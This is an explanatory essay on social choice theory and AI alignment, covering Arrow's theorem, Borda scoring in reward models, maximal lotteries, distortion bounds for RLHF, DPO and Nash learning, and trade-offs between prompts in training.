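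In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a less accurate reward model could train a language model better than a more accurate one if it separated the answers' scores more. In some cases, a proxy worked better than the true reward. The best choice also depended on the language model, because a reward model can clearly separate the answers that one model tends to write while giving nearly equal scores to the answers another tends to write. Benchmarks that report only how many pairs a reward model ranks correctly don't measure how well it separates a particular model's answers.

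## Which rules for combining preferences need to know how much people care?

Suppose a developer has to choose one of two answers for 100 users. Fifty-one of them prefer answer A, each by 0.1 units of utility, and the other 49 prefer answer B, each by 1. Majority rule picks A. Adding up utilities picks B, because its supporters would gain 49 units in total and A's supporters only 5.1.

The case for B requires unit comparability. Without it, we could divide every B supporter's utilities by ten, which would cut their total gain to 4.9 and make A the winner.

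### Why better individual measurements aren't enough

Majority rule works smoothly with two answers, but with three or more it can produce a cycle in which each answer loses to another. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some such defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five conditions that he placed on a rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking:

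- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, and not on where they place other options. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, whose preferences the group always follows.

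No rule meets all five. Majority rule fails only the second.

One might hope to escape by collecting utilities instead of rankings. But Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that interval-scale utilities lead to the same impossibility if they aren't comparable between people. "Cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons", he wrote, in a passage quoted by Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*

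Under independence, the rule must rank two options using only people's utilities for those two. Because the zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, any two unequal utilities can be rescaled into any other two in the same order. For example, multiplying 0 and 0.1 by ten gives 0 and 1. A third option would provide something to measure the gap against, but independence rules out using it. Only the order is left, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

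A rule can therefore escape by using comparisons between people or by giving up independence. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) argues that using richer information about welfare is more promising.

### Rules that use rankings or win rates

The Borda count violates independence. Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a color. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though most people rank blue first. If green were removed, blue would beat red 3 to 2.

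Borda needs only rankings, but it treats each step in a ranking as equally important for everyone. Red's two supporters put green between red and blue, so Borda counts their preference for red over blue as twice as strong as the other three people's opposite preference. Treating the steps as equal might be a reasonable guess if the options are evenly spread in quality, but it fails when some options are near-copies of others.

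Suppose the developer in the opening case adds a slightly worse paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below B. Borda now gives B 149 points and A 102. If the developer adds a paraphrase of A instead, A wins 151 to 98. Neither paraphrase adds information about how much the users care.

Reward models have the same problem. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda scores. This is because the best fit makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal its actual average win rate, which is a form of the Borda score. IPO uses this average win rate directly as the reward.

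Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbors, although someone still has to decide which answers count as near. They also note that the scores may no longer match Borda when answers share parameters, as they do in a real reward model. Training can then score one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the other. Many developers also replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority choice before training. The scores then follow a different rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win and picks blue in the color example.

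A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it. That is, if we draw one answer from the maximal lottery and one from any other lottery, a randomly chosen person is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second. When one answer beats every other by majority vote, the maximal lottery always picks that answer, so it picks blue in the color example and A in the opening case, with or without the paraphrases. When three answers form a cycle with equal majorities, it picks each with probability one third.

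Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries as a replacement for the Borda count in alignment. They prove that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates them. This method trains a language model to write answers that people prefer to those of any rival model, typically by making it compete against versions of itself. ("Nash" refers here to the equilibrium of that contest, and not to the Nash product described below.)

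Maximal lotteries ignore how much people care, so they don't rely on the Borda count's assumption about intensity. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count respect for majorities as an advantage, and it is one when everyone cares roughly the same amount. But in the opening case, it means that 51 nearly indifferent users always outvote 49 who care a great deal.

### Rules that use utilities

The utilitarian sum needs a common unit. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends adding up users' utilities in RLHF with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. The theorem assumes that each user's preferences and society's satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every user is, and that society treats users symmetrically. Society must then rank lotteries by the sum of users' utilities. But the theorem doesn't supply the common unit. With equal weights, the sum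 favors B if B's supporters have a utility gap of 1 between the two options, but favors A if we rescale that gap to 0.1.

Maximin chooses the option under which the worst-off person does best, so it requires that we can compare how well off different people are. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to groups of users. The method sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences and trains a reward model for each. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

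In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated the annotators. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a model trained with a single reward beat the starting model 55% of the time by the majority's standards but only 45% by the minority's. The maximin model beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's.

These results show that separate reward models can protect a minority from being outvoted, but they don't show that the method can identify who is worst off. Bradley-Terry training determines each group's scores only up to an added constant, and the published algorithm has no step that puts the groups' scores on a common level. Suppose one group scores two answers 1 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 1. Maximin gives each answer half the time. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but the first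 group now always looks worse off and gets its favorite answer every time. Developers could instead measure each group's gains from the starting model, but that would assume the starting model serves both groups equally well. The method also needs a common unit, because it compares average rewards.

The Nash product multiplies people's utilities, each measured from a zero point such as the outcome if nobody agrees. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the Nash product favors the first answer. With one person from each half, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten changes the products to 40 and 30 but leaves their order unchanged. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this property scale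 invariance.

Multiplying utilities therefore doesn't require a common unit, but it does require knowing where each person's zero lies. If the zero for the person who gets 3 were 1.5 points higher, the products would be 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the second answer would win. As Baccelli points out, a known zero for each person and positive utilities are enough for a rule to meet Arrow's other conditions, including independence.

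*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning a separate reward function for each group, then combining them by sum, minimum or product. In its example, half the population values three answers at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooled comparisons split 50–50 on every pair, so a single reward model can't identify the middle answer as a compromise. The sum can't either, because it is the same for all three answers. The minimum and the product both rank the middle answer highest, because it is the only one that neither group values at 0. Alternating equally between the two extreme answers would also give each group an average of 1/2, so the compromise wins only if the rule is applied to single answers rather than to averages.

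| Rule | Changes to people's utilities that leave the choice the same | Use in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | any increasing function, separately for each person | reward-model training, in effect |
| Maximal lottery | any increasing function, separately for each person | Nash learning from human feedback |
| Nash product | a positive multiple, separately for each person | Zhong and colleagues |
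| Utilitarian sum | the same positive multiple for everyone, plus a separate constant for each person | Zhong and colleagues |
| Maximin, for single answers | the same increasing function for everyone | Chakraborty and colleagues, who apply it to averages |

### Making exaggeration expensive

The simplest way to count intensity is score voting, in which each voter gives each option a number from 0 to 1 and the highest total wins. If everyone in the opening case reports honest scores, B wins. But voters can exaggerate the gap between two answers without penalty, and without misreporting which one they prefer. If every A supporter gives A a 1 and B a 0, A wins by 51 to 49.

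Voters can manipulate rankings too. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule that always picks a single winner, and under which at least three options can win, either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes lets someone gain by misreporting a ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter out of 15 changes the Borda winner by moving their second choice to the top and their third choice to the bottom. That voter needs to know that the race is close. With two options, exaggerating a score can never hurt, so a voter can do it without knowing whether the race is close.

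Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration by making each extra vote cost more than the last. Casting v votes costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. After v votes, the next one costs about 2v credits. Suppose a voter thinks that each vote has the same small chance p of changing the result, and that the preferred result is worth u credits. The voter buys votes until the next one costs as much as it is worth, which happens when 2v = pu, and so casts pu/2 votes. Someone who cares ten times as much casts ten times as many votes, so B wins the opening case. If every vote cost one credit instead, each person would buy either no votes or as many as they could afford.

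This argument measures intensity in credits, so it assumes that a credit is worth the same to everyone. If people pay with money, the rich can buy more votes for preferences that are no stronger. Equal budgets of credits that have no other use remove this advantage, but the votes then measure only how much each person cares about one question relative to the others. Suppose everyone gets 100 credits to spend on two questions. Someone who cares three times as much about the first casts about 9.5 votes on it and 3.2 on the second. Another person who cares ten times as much as the first person about both questions casts the same votes.

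Quadratic voting gives each person the same budget of credits and charges n² credits for n votes on a question. How people spend their credits shows how much they care about one question relative to others, but comparing people with each other requires assuming that a credit means the same to everyone. If 51 of 100 people preferred A to B and this were the only question, everyone would spend all 100 credits on it, and A would win by 510 votes to 490. B can win only if A's supporters would rather spend some of their credits on something else. Quadratic voting also rewards fake accounts, because ten votes cost 100 credits from one account but only 50 when split between two.

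How much exaggeration matters in alignment depends on who provides the feedback. Zhong and colleagues assume that people report honestly, though they acknowledge later work showing that methods like theirs can reward misreporting. Honesty is a reasonable assumption for paid annotators who will never use the model, but less so for political groups who know their ratings will shape a popular chatbot.

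### Are comparisons between people factual?

Arrow thought that comparing different people's welfare was meaningless. If utility only summarizes a person's choices, which don't fix its unit, there is no further fact about whether one person's gain is larger than another's. This argument works only if welfare comparisons must be based on choices to be meaningful. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) blames a similar standard, which the economist Paul Samuelson took from positivist philosophy, for leaving economists without an accepted language for discussing anything richer than choices. People also compare different people's welfare all the time, and hardly anyone doubts that a broken leg is worse for one person than a paper cut is for another.

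Whether comparisons of welfare between people are factual depends partly on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they are hardest to justify if welfare consists of private feelings, and easier if it consists of resources or what people are able to do. If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, we could treat everyone's best option as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad. But then a person satisfied by cheap food would count as no better off than a person who is satisfied only by caviar and gets it, which seems unfair to the person with modest tastes.

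A third view is that a society has to stipulate how to weigh people against each other. Baccelli argues that even rules that seem to avoid comparisons between people make them in another form. The Borda count compares people's preferences by the number of ranks between options. Relative utilitarianism, which rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them, compares shares of each person's range. With only two answers, relative utilitarianism becomes majority rule.

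The best defense of such a stipulation is that it can be a decision to give people equal influence rather than an estimate of how strongly they feel. "One person, one vote" gives people equal influence whether or not they care equally, and it spares them from having to prove how much they care. That is a good reason to let a majority settle how a chatbot should discuss a contested political question. But it doesn't justify choosing A if the 51 users merely like its tone and the 49 would follow its dangerous medical advice, because there is then plenty of evidence that the 49 have more to lose.

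The view that comparing how much different people care is meaningless doesn't help a developer who has to choose one answer for everyone, because every choice favors some users over others. Developers can sometimes avoid this by personalizing the model, so that 51 users get A and 49 get B. That works for tone and length, but not when an answer affects people other than the user who asked for it.

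## How much do users lose when training sees only their comparisons?

In the earlier example, 51 of 100 users prefer answer A by 0.1 units of utility and 49 prefer answer B by 1. If everyone values the answer they like less at 0, average utility is 0.051 with A and 0.49 with B, so choosing A gives users about a tenth of the utility they could have had. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell that B has the higher average, but may be able to limit how much users lose from a wrong choice.

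*The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) introduced a measure of such losses. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that users get at least half of the best achievable average, whatever utilities lie behind their votes.

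### What rankings guarantee

If utilities can take any values, choosing from rankings alone guarantees very little of the achievable utility. Voters who rank option A first might prefer it by 0.1 or by a millionth, so a rule that picks the winner without randomness can lose almost all of that utility. Picking one of m options at random secures, on average, at least 1/m of the highest average utility, and *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) points out that no rule does substantially better. Most researchers therefore assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1, which stipulates a common unit for all voters.

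Even then, the losses can be large. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which half the voters prefer *a* and half prefer *b*, so a rule that sees only these preferences may pick *a*. If *a*'s supporters value both options at about 1/2, while *b*'s supporters value *b* at 1 and *a* at 0, the average value is about 1/4 for *a* and 3/4 for *b*, a factor of about 3.

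The guarantee gets worse with more options. With m options, plurality, which picks the option that the most voters rank first, has a distortion of at most m². Its winner is the favorite of at least 1/m of the voters, and each of them must value a favorite at 1/m or more, so the winner's average utility is at least 1/m². No option can average more than 1. For ten options the bound is 100, and Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule with a single winner has distortion that grows more slowly than m². In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues found a lottery whose distortion grows only slightly faster than the square root of m, and proved that no lottery's distortion can grow more slowly than the square root.

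The Borda count has no such limit. Suppose nine users rank four answers. Three of the answers are each the favorite of three users, and all nine users rank the fourth answer second. The fourth answer wins with 18 points, while the others can get 12 each. If every user values only their favorite, the winning answer has no value to any of them.

### Why pooled training amounts to a Borda count

This matters for alignment because reward models trained on many people's comparisons rank answers by their Borda scores, which are their average win rates. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for pairs drawn evenly. The best-fitting model matches each answer's average win rate, and the higher it scores an answer, the higher the win rate it predicts for that answer against every opponent. Ranking answers by the model's scores therefore gives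 the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement between users as one kind of hidden context, which is information that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 0.1 units of utility when an answer mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 1, mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. But if everyone chooses according to their own utility, 80% of the comparisons favor answers that omit the grant, so training teaches the chatbot to omit it.

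The Borda count does not reflect how much the low-income students care. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a safeguard, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also prove that the Borda order matches the order of average utilities when users' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The grant example violates this condition, because low-income students deviate sharply on answers that mention the grant and not on others. Without a condition like this, no method can always recover the right order, even from unlimited comparisons.

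To study hidden context in real data, the researchers used a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of the jailbreaks, one trained only on the helpfulness labels did so for 52.4%, and one trained on both for 25.1%. Almost any way of pooling the labels would produce an intermediate rate, so this is better evidence that hidden context matters than that the Borda count caused the problem. Learning a distribution of scores for each answer, then judging the answer by the low end of that distribution, cut the 25.1% rate to 13.4%, but accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

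### How noise reveals some of the intensity

The infinite distortion of the Borda count assumes that users always choose the answer they value more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked what happens if each user makes mistakes according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. Every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, and

P(user prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

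Here β measures how reliably users choose the answer they value more. It is not the weight of the KL penalty, which is also usually written β. At β = 5, a user picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 0.7% of the time.

Mistakes of this kind can reverse the result in the opening case. At β = 5, A's supporters, who barely prefer it, choose it 62% of the time, while B's supporters choose B 99.3% of the time. B wins 68% of comparisons, although 51 of the 100 users prefer A. At β = 50, users make so few mistakes that A wins again, with 51% of comparisons.

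The chance of choosing an answer follows a logistic curve, which flattens as the utility gap grows, so the pooled win rate underweights strong preferences. At β = 5, a gap of 0.01 raises the win rate 1.25 percentage points above an even split, and a gap of 1 raises it by 49.3 points. A preference 100 times as strong therefore has only about 39 times as much influence. If the chance rose in a straight line with the gap, users would lose nothing, because the pooled win rate would give the average gap exactly.

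Gölz and colleagues turn this flattening into a case that no method can solve. A small minority of users values one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The majority values the special answer at 0 and all the others at some tiny amount, such as 0.01. The size of the minority is set so that the special answer wins exactly half its comparisons with each of the others. At β = 5, this requires a minority of 2.47%, because

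0.0247 × 49.3 ≈ 0.9753 × 1.25.

The ordinary answers also split evenly with each other, since every user values them equally. Every win rate is then one half, so even unlimited data would look like coin flips. But the special answer's average utility is 0.0247, while the others average 0.9753 × 0.01 = 0.00975. The special answer is about 2.5 times as good, and a developer can only guess which one it is. The expected loss is a factor of 1.4 with two answers and approaches 2.5 as the number of answers grows.

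As the majority's preference becomes even weaker, the factor approaches

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.53 at β = 5. This is the logistic curve's slope at a gap of zero divided by its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1, so it measures how much the curve flattens. No method can guarantee a lower distortion if each user provides one comparison.

Several comparisons from each user could help, because they show which choices came from the same person. Suppose every user in the example compares the special answer with two ordinary ones. If each user's mistakes are independent, the special answer wins both comparisons for 25.6% of users, because the minority almost always chooses it both times. An ordinary answer compared with two other ordinary ones wins both for 25% of users. That difference would identify the special answer in a large enough dataset. RLHF, DPO and Nash learning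 can't use this difference, because they pool the comparisons without recording who made them.

### What RLHF and Nash learning guarantee

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model so that no rival's answers are preferred to its own more than half the time. In the worst case, it does as well as any method can. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that if no answer beats every other by majority vote, the equilibrium model must choose at random among several answers.

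Gölz and colleagues prove the equilibrium model's guarantee by comparing it with the rival that has the highest average utility. The equilibrium model wins at least half its comparisons against any rival, including this one. At β = 5, when a user prefers the equilibrium model's answer, its win rate with that user exceeds one half by at most 1.25 times the utility gap. When a user prefers the rival's answer, the win rate falls below one half by at least 0.493 times the gap. Since utilities are never negative, the equilibrium model can win half its comparisons overall only if 1.25 times its average utility is at least 0.493 times the rival's. The rival's average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times the equilibrium model's, the same factor as in the unsolvable case.

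RLHF guarantees less. Without a KL penalty or limit, training puts all its probability on the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is always higher than Nash learning's and at most the square of it. For large β, Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered the upper limit to twice Nash learning's distortion. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. Combining the two papers' formulas gives:

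| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Distortion of RLHF and DPO, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 5.07 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 10.0 |

The guarantees are weaker when users choose more reliably, because their choices then reveal less about how much they care. Gölz and colleagues suggest that users might choose the worst possible answer over the best about 1% of the time. That rate implies a β of 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34 for Nash learning, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

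None of these figures grows with the number of answers. In the classic results, where voters make no mistakes, plurality is the best rule that picks a single winner. But Alipour and Goyal show that when voters do make mistakes, plurality's distortion at β = 5 can exceed 70 if there are enough answers, while the Borda count's stays at or below 5.07. Plurality uses only each voter's first choice, so similar answers can split the votes of the people who like them.

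### Why a KL limit can make RLHF much worse

In practice, developers don't let the trained model put all its probability on one answer. Gölz and colleagues represent this with a limit on the KL divergence from the starting model, and prove that a KL penalty has the same effect as some limit. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, because its proof works for any set of rival models within the limit, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

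The problem arises when most comparisons involve answers that the trained model can hardly ever give. Take three answers and β = 5:

| | Value to 97% of users | Value to 3% of users | Average | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

Seventy-one percent of users would choose A over B. Suppose C appears in the data about 200 times as often as A or B. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on their comparisons with C, which they nearly always lose. The small minority's strong preference for B gives it a few extra wins against C. The majority's milder preference for A barely affects the scores, because C beats both answers by such a wide margin. RLHF therefore scores B above A.

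This does harm only when the trained model can't give C, which has the highest score. Suppose the starting model gives A and B about half the time each and almost never gives C. A KL limit of ln 2 allows training to move all the probability to either A or B, but keeps C very rare. RLHF moves it to B, although A is 6.5 times as good on average. In the same construction with β = 10, an even smaller minority can make RLHF choose an answer more than 600 times worse than the alternative. Nash learning chooses A in both cases because it uses the win rate of A against B directly.

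The example requires a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match, the more relevant case for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers. Mismatches occur when developers reuse comparisons of other models' answers. RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if some pairs of answers can be compared more often than the frequency of each answer would imply.

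### The top of a leaderboard

Arena fits the same Bradley-Terry model to its votes, so Gölz and colleagues apply their results to it. They define a model's usability as its average utility for a random user with a random prompt. In the worst case, for large β, another model on the leaderboard could be nearly β times as usable as the top-ranked one. They also worry that Arena shows new and leading models more often, because uneven pairing removes the upper limit on distortion. Arena's reweighting should reduce this problem, but it can't recover the strength of preferences that the logistic curve has flattened.

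They suggest considering other rules, including the Copeland rule, which ranks models by how many others they beat in a majority of votes. Alipour and Goyal have since shown that switching to it wouldn't improve the worst case much. The Copeland rule has the same upper bound as the Borda count, and for large β its distortion also comes close to β. Any rule that names a single winner from win rates rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 5β/8, compared with β/2 for a maximal lottery. A leaderboard could publish the lottery's probabilities, but readers who want to know which model is best would still have to pick one.

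### Where the zero and the unit come from

Gölz and colleagues don't assume that each user's utilities add up to 1, but they still need a common unit, which they get by using the same β for everyone. A user's choices depend only on β times the utility gap. Someone with a β of 10 and a gap of 0.5 makes the same choices as someone with a β of 5 and a gap of 1, so careful users (those with a high β) look like users who care more. If β varied, Nash learning's guarantee would apply to the average of users' utilities after each is multiplied by that user's β, which would give careful users extra weight.

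Distortion is a ratio of average utilities, so it also requires a scale with a meaningful zero, which an interval scale lacks. In the unsolvable case, adding 0.5 to every utility changes nobody's choices and leaves the special answer ahead by the same 0.015. But the special answer's average rises from 0.025 to 0.525 and the others' from 0.010 to 0.510, so the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.03.

If no answer is worse than getting none, one could define zero as the value of getting no answer. A distortion of 2.5 would then mean that users might get only 40% of the benefit a chatbot could provide. Harmful answers would have negative utilities on this scale, so the definition doesn't suit them. *The Sign Estimator* gives an example in which 70% of users slightly prefer an answer to a neutral option, by one unit of log-odds, and 30% strongly dislike it. The answer wins at least 51% of comparisons however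 much the 30% dislike it, so RLHF picks it and average utility can fall without limit. The bounds for Nash learning and unconstrained RLHF hold only because the model excludes such cases.

Another objection is that bad cases may be rare. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) points out that distortion measures a rule by its worst results, however seldom they occur, so it may not explain why some rules work well in practice. For example, Boutilier and colleagues proved that the Borda count has the highest expected utility of any rule when utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, even though its distortion on rankings is infinite. A developer who has actual rankings could also use what *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) calls the instance-optimal rule, which picks the lottery with the smallest worst-case loss for those rankings alone.

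### Losses in tests

Tests have found much smaller losses than the worst cases allow. *The Sign Estimator* used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other. A reward model trained in the usual way ranked about 13% of the pairs differently from the population's average utility.

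The paper's alternative cut this to under 8%. It trains the reward model to predict which answer in a pair most users prefer, not the size of the majority. If users' deviations from the average are symmetric, so that strong likes and strong dislikes balance, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility. The simulated people didn't meet this condition exactly, but the method still helped. It would fail in the Pell Grant example, where the strong preferences are all on one side. The test calculated each person's "true" utilities from choice probabilities with the logistic formula, so it couldn't show whether those utilities measure how much people care.

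Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead used 3,369 people's own ratings of four coffees. They rescaled the ratings to serve as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and hid the ratings from the learning methods. They assumed that people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case for which the theory provides no guarantee. They measured the loss for whichever of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, did worst. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for that group.

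Their own method, which gives different groups different lotteries, reduced the figure to 1.08. Personalization helps most when the members of a group agree. If half of users value two answers at 1 and 0 and the other half at 0 and 1, any single lottery has an average utility of 1/2, while giving each half its favorite raises the average to 1. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the distortion for a group approaches 1 when almost all its members share a favorite that the KL limit allows. If knowing a user's group gives no information about what the user likes, the worst case is the same as without groups.

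The coffee test had little room for large losses, since even serving a coffee at random had a distortion of only 1.12 for the worst-off group, lower than Nash learning's. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played different kinds of reader and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, two of them wrong. Choosing at random had a distortion of 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the personalized method. Neither test included RLHF, and neither involved a minority with far more to lose than everyone else, the case where the theory predicts the largest losses.

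## Can comparisons show which prompts matter most?

Halpern and colleagues point out that identical comparisons can come from groups of people with very different amounts at stake. The same problem arises for a single person with settled preferences, because one language model has to answer many prompts. A change that improves some answers can worsen others, and choosing between two models then depends on how much each prompt matters.

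### Agreeing on every answer but not on the model

Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. On one, model A corrects a dangerous error in medical advice, and the developer values that correction at 100. On the other two, model B has slightly better spelling and style, worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three prompts, but A is the better model because 100 is more than 0.4.

Another developer, building a tool for novelists, might value the three improvements at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. This developer should choose B, yet both developers would label every pair of answers the same way.

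Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons between answers to the same prompt can always find the best available model. In their proof, model A has the better answer to one prompt and model B has the better answer to another. Two possible developers agree on this, but one prefers A because the first prompt matters more to them, and the other prefers B because the second does. Their labels are identical, so any method must pick the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model. More labels can't help, because the two developers would agree on those too.

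The proof assumes that the developer's preferences between models meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. There is then a reward r(x, y) for giving answer y to prompt x, and the developer prefers whichever model has the higher expected reward, added up over all prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that r(x, y) can be replaced by

a × r(x, y) + b(x)

without changing the ranking of models, and that no other replacement is safe. The factor a must be positive and the same for every prompt, but the constant b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt. The constant cancels when two models are compared, as it does when people's utilities are added up. Dividing only the medical rewards by 1,000 would turn 100 into 0.1 and make B the better model. Choosing between models therefore requires unit comparability between prompts, but not level comparability.

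Economists use the same mathematics to describe someone who must choose an action before knowing the state of the world. In this case, the model is the action, the prompts are the possible states, and the answers are the outcomes. Economists usually assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. That assumption would provide a common unit across prompts, but it would also mean that a given text is equally good in reply to any prompt, which is plainly false.

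How much a prompt matters depends on how often users send it and how much is at stake when they do. Developers can count how often a prompt appears, but comparing two answers to it shows only which is better, not how much is at stake.

### How often does this matter in training?

If one available model gave the best answer to every prompt, ranking the answers would be enough to identify it. Trade-offs between prompts arise because a model has limited capacity and because developers limit how much training can change it.

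Suppose there are two prompts, each with a good and a bad answer that the starting model gives equally often. Training can change the model, but the KL divergences on the two prompts can add up to at most ln 2. If training uses all of this on one prompt, the model always gives the good answer there and still gives it 50% of the time on the other. If training splits it evenly, the model gives the good answer 89% of the time on both. Splitting is better if the prompts matter equally. But if a good answer is worth 100 on a medical prompt and 0.2 on the other, splitting produces the bad medical answer 11% of the time and gains only 0.08 on the other prompt.

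Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs in a DPO run by tracking the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, on 100 pairs of answers they had kept out of training. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts was higher than at the start. DPO's loss starts at ln 2 for every pair and rises above that only if the model's odds of giving the preferred answer rather than the rejected one fall below the starting model's. Training therefore moved the model in the wrong direction on these pairs, although nobody judged whether the answers it wrote had become worse. Some of the increases may not be trade-offs, because the model may have failed to generalize to a prompt it hadn't seen or the label may have been wrong.

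In a small experiment, labelers compared two models' answers to three prompts and then said which model they preferred overall. DPO used only the comparisons and could choose only a mixture of the two models, so it favored whichever model won more prompts. The favored model matched the labeler's overall preference in 83% of 401 cases.

That is about what one would expect from ignoring the stakes, so it offers little reassurance. If the three differences in value were independent draws from the same bell curve centered on zero, counting wins would pick the right model 84% of the time. Counting does worse when one prompt matters more than all the others combined. If each model is equally likely to win each prompt, the model that wins most of the prompts also wins the important one 75% of the time with three prompts, but only 54% of the time with 101.

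### A strategy that is never the best

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that training can miss the best model, but it doesn't show how much worse the result can be. Zhao and colleagues put a lower limit on the worst-case loss, using a simplified picture of how language models learn.

They assume that a model acquires m response strategies in its initial training, such as answering directly or checking each step, and that later training changes only which strategy the model uses for which prompts. They also assume that the model sorts prompts into a limited number of internal categories and uses the same strategy, or the same random mix of strategies, for every prompt in a category. As support, they cite evidence that reasoning behaviors are present before later training and that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well.

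The set-up is like an election in which the prompts are voters and the strategies are candidates. Each prompt's ballot ranks the strategies by the value of the answers they produce for that prompt. The internal categories are like electoral districts, because each category needs a single strategy for all the prompts in it.

The following example adapts one from Zhao and colleagues. The model can't tell the three prompts apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them:

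| Strategy | Easy prompt 1 | Easy prompt 2 | Hard prompt | Total value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Check each step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Write a program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Checking each step has the highest total, even though it isn't the best strategy for any single prompt. RLHF, which follows the Borda count, would train the model to answer directly. No other rule that uses only these rankings can reliably do better, because the rankings would be the same if checking were worth 0.1 on every prompt. Its total would then be 0.3, and answering directly would be best.

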